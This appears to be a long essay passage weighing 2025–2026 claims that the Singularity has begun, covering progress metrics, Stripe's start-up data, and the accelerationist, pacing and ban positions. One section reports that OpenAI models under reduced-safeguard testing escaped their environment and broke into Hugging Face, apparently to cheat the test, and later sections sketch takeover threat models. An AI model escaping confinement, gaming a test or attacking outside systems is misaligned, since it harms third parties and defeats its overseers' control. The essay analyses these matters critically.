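There is good evidence that AI itself is changing faster. Shivam reports that METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete at least half the time, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026. Anthropic's leading models once came out 444 days apart, and by 2026 the average gap was about 60 days. The shorter gap is weaker evidence, because a company can release smaller improvements more often and give each one a new version number.

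Outside AI the change is harder to find. FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* describes the effects on productivity and employment as barely visible. Marcus points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has long warned about superintelligence, made a different objection: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Vinge would have agreed. Clark told his audience that Vinge defined the Singularity as the moment when AI makes science advance faster than people can keep up with, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and expected the speed to result from it.

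The idea of the Singularity as a loss of foresight fits the announcements badly, because the people making them keep offering forecasts. Altman says the outcome will be hugely positive, and Clark cites figures for 2030 from his company's economists. Stripe comes closest to Vinge's view when it says that nobody can know in detail how AI will reshape the world and that many wise people's predictions have already failed. But at least one of Altman's forecasts has held up. In June 2025 he wrote that systems able to "figure out novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026. In July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades. A year is a short time, but a forecaster who can see that far ahead has not yet reached Vinge's opaque wall.

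Critics could quote Altman himself on self-improvement. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been met, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Clark wrote in *Import AI 458* in May 2026 that people "might soon" build a system able to develop its own successor. Five months later he declared that the Singularity was here, but his reasons concerned science in general, and he did not claim that such a system existed.

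Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. An experiment at Anthropic shows how far self-improvement had progressed. Claude agents closed 97 per cent of the performance gap in a safety research problem, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

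Klainerman argues that improving the parts of such a process is very different from making it sustain itself. Google's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its own underlying language model, but people set its goals. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components of a cell but cannot get them to keep one another going. He also asks what goal an engineer could have given a machine to make it discover calculus or the theory of evolution. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects AI to replace all of science. It matters less for the loop itself, because much of the recent progress in AI came from larger models and many small engineering gains, and a machine might continue that work without inventing anything comparable to calculus.

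Good's argument also depends on a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Altman claims that ChatGPT is already, in a sense, more powerful than anyone in history, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it every day. By that measure, the telephone network surpassed every human long ago. Marcus applies a stricter test, a list of ten achievements from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. A machine as good as the best people should be capable of all ten, and by Marcus's count current AI can manage at most two.

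The merger has not taken place either. Altman wrote that "the merge happens slowly" and that some people would probably decide to "plug in" one day. In a 2017 blog post he had argued that the merge was already under way, because phones and social media steer what people do and feel. That is a much looser sense of the word than Kurzweil's, which involved nanorobots. According to Kahn, both Musk and Altman have described merging with computers as humanity's only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. If they are right, it is bad news that the takeoff has started before the merger.

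### Stripe's new companies

Stripe's claim is easier to check than the others because it is based on business statistics. The company saw "a large inflection in long-run trends", above all a huge increase in the number of new firms. Its own net revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for founding companies in Delaware, had more than doubled since January. Kahn also reports that new sign-ups to Stripe were up 50 per cent, and that the median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

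These changes are large, but Stripe acknowledges that its customers don't represent the whole economy, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. According to its letter, 88 per cent of the companies on a *Forbes* list of leading AI firms build on Stripe, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a boom in AI spending reaches Stripe before almost anyone else. The same money can also pass through Stripe more than once. If a customer pays a start-up $100 and the start-up pays $60 of that to the company whose AI model it uses, Stripe may handle $160 in payments for $100 worth of service.

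MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* compares Stripe with Adyen, a European competitor that mostly serves large established businesses and whose revenue grew 21 per cent in the same half-year. The difference suggests that the surge is concentrated among AI firms and start-ups, since one would expect a singularity that lifted commerce in general to benefit both companies. Stripe had also bought several companies, and outsiders cannot tell how much of its growth came from those acquisitions.

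Atlas may have grown partly by taking business from its competitors. *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* gives Atlas a fifth of one common type of Delaware corporation, while the August letter puts its share of all Delaware incorporations at more than a quarter. The two shares may not count the same kinds of company. If they do, the rise from a fifth to a quarter would have increased Atlas's numbers by 25 per cent even if total Delaware incorporations had not grown. That would explain a substantial part of the doubling, but not most of it.

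The national figures allow a broader check. In *The Receipts // Census Bureau Business Formation Statistics*, Finney (2026) averages the official count of applications to start a business. The last row comes from the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026).

| Period | Applications per month | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2019 | 290,000 | |
| 2022 | 425,000 | +47% |
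| 2025 | 468,000 | +10% |
| January to April 2026 | 483,000 | +3% |
| September 2026 | 535,000 | +11% |

Business applications rose faster in 2026 than in the years just before, but there was no unusual change around 1 January. The biggest jump came with the pandemic, and Stripe's own economists date the latest acceleration to late 2024. In *The age of the solopreneur*, Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026) also found that applications from businesses likely to employ people stayed roughly stable, so almost all the growth came from people working alone. The Census Bureau expects about 29,000 of September's 535,000 applications, or one in eighteen, to become businesses with a payroll within a year.

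Some of the rest will never trade. Entrepreneur's *Business Formation Is Booming. What's Driving the Surge?* (2026) mentions shell companies and firms that exist only to protect their owners from liability. Tedeschi and his colleagues have good evidence against the suspicion that most new businesses using Stripe are empty. Among businesses that joined Stripe in 2025, the share that took in $1 million within a year was about 30 per cent higher than among those that joined in 2023. If the newcomers were mostly inactive, that share should have fallen.

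AI is a plausible cause, since a person who can get software to write code and answer customers has less need to hire. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Economic Institute found applications from one-person firms had risen more than 20 per cent since early 2025, and linked the rise to AI tools. But people also start businesses when they cannot find a job. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* reports that start-ups had already begun to shrink in early 2023, when interest rates were rising and hiring was weak, and that analysts at the investment firm Citadel thought these conditions might be part of the reason. The number of applications alone cannot separate the causes, but comparing one-person firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't would help.

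Collison was more tentative about an earlier surge, in which the median company in that year's group earned 39 per cent more than the previous year's median. In *Atlas Year*, he wrote that he was not exactly sure how to explain it, and suggested AI and stablecoins (digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money) as possible causes. With the 50 per cent figure for 2026, growth appears to be accelerating.

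Stripe also asks its investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times the present one. It says the world would be 80 per cent of the way there if everyone produced as much as the average Irish person. MBI Deep Dives points out that Ireland's output is a notoriously poor guide to its economy, because multinational companies book profits from patents and trademarks there. Even without a singularity, the world economy would grow tenfold in 78 years at 3 per cent a year, which is about the recent pace.

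Someone who agrees with Stripe therefore has to accept that AI is helping many more people start small businesses and that companies should prepare for rapid change, but not that any machine is more intelligent than a person. Stripe distinguishes its use of the word "singularity" from "millenarian forecasts". TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) concludes that this singularity is "all about money".

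### The break-in at Hugging Face

James Barrat, whose book on superintelligence warned of human extinction, was the only expert Shivam quoted who agreed with Altman. His evidence was an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days before the interview. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, with the usual safeguards deliberately reduced. The models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the attackers over several days. Barrat concluded that AI had already "slipped from our control".

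Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI had launched the test, and that either a physical barrier or the ordinary safeguards would have prevented what happened. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The economist Ajay Agrawal argued more generally that AI systems "do not want anything", and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives.

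These replies show that the incident was not the Singularity, but they are less reassuring than they seem. Vinge's worry about confinement applied wherever a machine's goals came from, and a system can do enormous damage while pursuing a goal that a person gave it. Developers will also keep testing models with the safeguards off, because they need to know what the models can do. If OpenAI could not confine systems that were in most respects less able than its own engineers, that supports Vinge's doubt that anyone could confine a superhuman one. Barrat was right to take the incident seriously, but it is evidence about what might happen later, not evidence for Altman's claim about the present.

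### Who gains from the claim

Marcus explains the announcements by saying that making outlandish claims is part of a chief executive's job. Altman, Musk and Clark do stand to gain, because they help to run companies that need enormous sums from investors, and a technology that will transform everything is worth more than a useful office tool. Stripe's letter announced the company's largest acquisition, OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. Press reports of the price range from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion, although investors had valued the firm at $1.3 billion in May, according to the Free Press Journal. Stripe also used the singularity as an argument for remaining a private company, and FT Alphaville observes that the head of a public company might have had to explain what the word meant.

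We have reason to trust a claim less when the speaker has a motive for making it. The motive doesn't show that the claim is false, because a company would profit from announcing a real singularity as well as an imaginary one. It also doesn't show that the speaker is lying, because people who expected superintelligence were more likely than others to found AI companies. Altman says he has been waiting for this his whole life. The critics have interests too. Marcus has a bet and a reputation as a sceptic to defend, and Barrat writes books about the danger.

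How the speakers spend their money is better evidence of what they believe. Stripe's purchase of OpenRouter for billions of dollars suggests that it believes its own claim, because that is a lot to spend on publicity. But Stripe paid mostly in its own shares. Investors had raised its valuation from $91.5 billion to $159 billion in the year to February 2026, so the enthusiasm for AI that raised OpenRouter's price also raised the value of the shares Stripe paid with.

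Clark's remarks are harder to explain as marketing, because they stress the dangers of his own product. The Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026) reports that, on a panel at the same meetings in Bangkok, he compared AI to a Formula 1 car at night, perhaps without brakes, and said that the toys he buys for his children face stricter regulation than "the literal superintelligence I work on". A sceptic could answer that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, and that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin small ones. Clark's motives remain uncertain, so the evidence he cites has to be judged separately. That evidence indicates that AI is speeding up some kinds of research.

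### What a gentle singularity keeps of Vinge's idea

Altman's event horizon is a good image for a change that nobody notices, and Bostrom also compared the moment to falling into a black hole. But if people cannot tell from the inside when they cross, nobody can justifiably announce that they have. Altman took better account of this difficulty in his joke of January 2025 than in his essay.

He also wrote that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve. If so, a singularity might feel ordinary to those living through it. But this description, like Kurzweil's knee of the curve, fits any point on an exponential, so it gives no reason to think that the takeoff began in 2025. It also makes the claim very hard to refute, because a defender can explain unchanged daily life by calling the singularity gentle and cite any astonishing event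 as evidence that it has arrived.

Vinge left open whether the break would be sudden. The changes in work and ideas that he expected beforehand describe 2025 and 2026 fairly well, but he considered them signs that the Singularity was still to come. Hassabis's "foothills" wording is therefore closer to Vinge's view than Altman's announcement is, and even Marcus called that wording safer.

A slow singularity could still end where Vinge said it would, with minds that people can neither understand nor control. Altman still predicts the feedback loop and superintelligence, but not the end of the human era. He bases his optimism on a two-step plan. The first step is to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what people collectively want in the long run, and the second is to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By his own account, the alignment problem was still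 unsolved when he declared that the takeoff had started. The calm of 2025 is weak evidence that the singularity will be gentle, because the machines of 2025 were not superintelligent. If the plan works, the result will resemble Good's docile machine more than anything Vinge described.

Altman's image also implies that nobody can turn back, since nothing that crosses an event horizon can return. He offers no argument for this, and Marcus points out that people can still switch the machines off. Tom could accept everything Altman says about the pace of AI yet still conclude that a slow start leaves time for a treaty.

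## 2025 and 2026: hasten, pace or stop

By the time Altman announced that the Singularity had begun, people who shared his forecast were asking governments for incompatible things. Some wanted governments not to interfere, some wanted them to slow AI down, and others wanted them to ban superintelligence. A few were content for machines to replace humanity. Gebru and Torres would still put most of these people under one acronym, TESCREAL.

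### Hasten

In May 2022 a Twitter user who called himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and invited others to join, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He and another anonymous user, Bayeslord, argued that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy. Since intelligence and markets do this well, they thought people should help both to grow as fast as possible. They said they had no particular loyalty to biological life. Journalists later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google scientist. Stammler's question about the eclipse applies to his argument, because a movement is unnecessary if the universe guarantees the result.

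The investor Marc Andreessen gave a more practical argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". He listed existential risk and tech ethics among the ideas he opposed, and wanted to deliberately accelerate technology to fulfil Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns.

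If superintelligence ended all death on the day it arrived, which is a generous assumption, each year of delay would mean about 55 million deaths, at 150,000 a day. But if arriving a year earlier raised the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point, that would mean 82 million deaths on average, in a population of about 8.2 billion. Andreessen's argument therefore holds only if each year gained adds less than about two-thirds of a percentage point of risk. Counting future generations would lower that limit much further.

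Accelerationists can accept this arithmetic because they consider the risks very low or nonexistent, as Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* explains. A few months before his manifesto, Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and will not come alive any more than a toaster will. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to doubt this reassurance, since the damage did not depend on whether OpenAI's agents wanted anything.

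*The Slow Death of the Accelerationist* (2026) describes the movement as mostly dead and rarely mentioned on Twitter or popular technology podcasts. Its policy still has support. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against politicians who favour strict AI laws. *AI Tech Brief* quotes the Democratic congressman Greg Casar telling his party not to "let the AI money silence us".

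The usual argument for hurrying is now about China more than the universe. In September 2026, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Like Vinge's argument from competition, this is a reason to hurry only if the winner can control what it has built.

### Make way for successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, expects AI to succeed humanity and thinks people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. He made the case in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", and again in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

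1. Humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass to AI or to people enhanced by it. He sees this as a major stage in the history of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars to living things that copy themselves, and is now moving to things that are designed. In his view, people can choose to regard the machines as offspring and be proud of them, as Moravec did with his "mind children". Sutton asks for no particular law, but anyone who agreed with him would have little reason to support a ban.

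All four steps are predictions, and expecting an outcome is not a reason to welcome it. The citizens of a small country may expect a stronger neighbour to conquer it and still have good reason to resist. The first step is also too weak to support Sutton's conclusion, because countries with no shared view of how to run the world agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A treaty on superintelligence would be far harder to negotiate and enforce, but it wouldn't require a world government either.

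Sutton said in the interview that he would want any such change to be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with succession, because one laboratory could start it for everyone, including people who had refused.

Someone can also welcome machine successors without wanting them soon, because anyone who cares which machines inherit the future has a reason to take time over building them. Daniel Faggella, who writes about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, supported the July 2026 letter on pacing. He called one extreme "hurl uncontrollable AGI into the world" and the other international tyranny.

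### Pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, his co-founder Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The employees wrote that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools were to be used only if a slowdown became necessary.

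The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this caution helped the organisers collect signatures, because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but the signatories were still a small minority of staff. By one count, 546 people at Anthropic had signed, or nearly 10 per cent of its staff, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory.

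Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the letter far too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or over 90 per cent. He added that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and called for slower progress now in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because studying the models available then to prevent such dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers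 could learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

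According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He later said that research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding them back would protect people from misuse of a released model, but the July break-in involved models that a company was still testing internally. In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

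On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law. Its most original part is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve future models. This would lengthen what Ord calls the generation time. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

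Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Delay to the full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, for every improvement | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, if Anthropic kept it up | About 2 weeks |
| Training run postponed by six weeks | The run's dangerous capabilities arrive 2 or 3 days later |

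These are middle estimates from a model with very wide ranges, and Lifland suspects that the last is a little too low. The estimates suggest that the announced measures would fall far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligence safe will take many years, so even two would not be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If China refused, he would resume research, but only as fast as America needed to keep its lead. Nobody has solved a safety problem like this one, and the choice between pacing and stopping depends heavily on how long it takes to solve.

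Other critics worry about who would control the pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei has plans for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Large companies in regulated industries have done this before. Amodei's rules would exempt most start-ups because they would cover only the most advanced models, but a new competitor would need to build such models to catch up.

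### Stop until it is safe

Yudkowsky, who in 2000 had hoped to bring about the Singularity by 2010, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares in September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not design the systems' goals. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. A superintelligence trained to be helpful could likewise end up pursuing something its makers never intended. It could use the planet's resources for its own ends without hating humanity, and people would have no chance to learn from the failure and try again.

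Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that puts all large collections of advanced chips under international supervision. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without it. Governments would also have to be willing to destroy a secret data centre if its owners refused to shut it down.

Critics of the book doubt that evolution is a good guide to AI development. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect a human mind, whereas developers can test a model, look inside it and train it again. Improvement may also be gradual enough for developers to learn from weaker systems, as Amodei hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that testing a system too weak to seize power may not show what it will do once it can. Both sides can accept that AI is useful while disagreeing about whether good behaviour in a weaker system will carry over to a far stronger one.

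A broader coalition supports a conditional ban. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released its Statement on Superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition that governments would not lift until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, and "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

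The signatories describe it differently. In Asia Times, one called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban rather than a temporary pause. Stuart Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings fit the text, because a ban with conditions could end in five years or never. Maria could sign if she expected scientists to solve the problem soon, and Tom could sign if he expected them to fail.

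The conditions are also the weakest part of the Statement. It doesn't say who would judge whether a scientific consensus existed, or how scientists could be sure about a kind of machine that nobody had been allowed to build. Its supporters can answer that engineers prove much about a nuclear reactor before they switch it on. But those engineers have a well-tested theory of how the fuel behaves, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of superintelligence.

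### What the public wants

Surveys give the campaigners considerable support:

| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 5,023 American adults | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 50% more concerned than excited, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
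| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% say not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| The same survey | The same sample | Regulation of advanced AI | 73% want robust regulation, 5% support the status quo |

Two of the three organisations campaign for restrictions, so their choice of questions deserves attention. The 64 per cent includes both people who never want superhuman AI and people who might be eager for it once it is safe. Someone who thinks such AI is impossible can also choose that answer without giving anything up.

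Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin (2026) reports in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He appears to have subtracted from 100 the 5 per cent who chose one option, which a reader's comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) gives as the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". People who want fast development with some rules would not have chosen that option, and neither would people with no opinion. The survey shows strong support for regulation, but it does not show that 95 per cent of Americans oppose a race.

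A question can also easily confuse expecting superintelligence with wanting it. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, half of the American respondents expected AI with feelings within about five years, and 69 per cent supported a ban on it. Reporting only the first result could have made the public seem enthusiastic.

The confusion is worse when one question covers both expecting superintelligence and wanting it. Imagine 100 people, of whom 60 expect superintelligence within twenty years and 30 want it, including 20 who also expect it.

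| Question | Number who say yes |
|---|---|
| Do you expect superintelligence within twenty years? | 60 |
| Do you want it? | 30 |
| Will superintelligence arrive within twenty years and make life better? | About 20 |

About 80 people answer no to the third question, but half of them expect superintelligence and don't want it. Tom would answer no, and so would someone who wants superintelligence but thinks it is centuries away. "Do you support the Singularity?" is an even worse question, because each respondent has to guess which of the questions it means. A useful survey would ask separately whether people expect superintelligence, whether they would want it if it were safe, and what they think the law should be now.

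### Asking for a slower pace while building

Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun and would be hugely positive. In September he agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and in November he and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence. OpenAI continued to build more capable models. Clark had signed the July letter before he announced the Singularity in October.

In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) remarked, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." According to *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interviewer reminded Altman in October of a television sketch about AI companies with the line "We urge you, to urge us to stop," and Altman said it was funny because it was true.

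The defence is that no company can stop the race by leaving it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off. With two companies, the value of each outcome to one of them might be:

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
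|---|---|---|
| The company slows down | 3 | 1 |
| The company races | 4 | 2 |

Each company gets one more point by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 points each. If a law made both slow down, each would get 3. A company can therefore race while sincerely asking for the law, just as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If one stopped, another would probably reach the same point within months, perhaps with less concern for safety.

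This defence depends on the numbers in the table. If superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, racing against a slower rival would be worth 0 instead of 4, and the company should slow down whenever it expects its rival to do so. If its rival races anyway, the company gains nothing by racing too. The defence works for someone who thinks the winner would probably survive and benefit despite serious danger, but not for someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that everyone would die.

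A leading AI company also has far more influence than a single taxpayer. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", because competitors try to catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it bound everyone, including China. Amodei has called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If he would reject even a pause that bound those states, the prisoner's dilemma doesn't explain why he keeps building. His reason would be that he thinks the benefits are worth the risk, which is a consistent position.

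If Altman means his image of the event horizon literally, the limits he asks for cannot work. If he means only that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a slower pace is still possible. His promise of a hugely positive result must then be conditional too, because limits would be unnecessary if success were guaranteed.

Both companies have made sacrifices that suggest they are sincere. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. Anthropic's delay was also voluntary. But Brockman, who signed OpenAI's call for limits, had helped fund the campaign against strict AI laws. He could consistently oppose separate rules in fifty states and favour a national law, so what he supports when Congress has a bill to vote on will be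 better evidence of his sincerity. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest. It raised $81.3 billion in a share sale less than two weeks before Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and its new shareholders presumably expect it to grow.

Both companies have also said what would make them stop altogether. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Neither company made its promise depend on what its rivals did.
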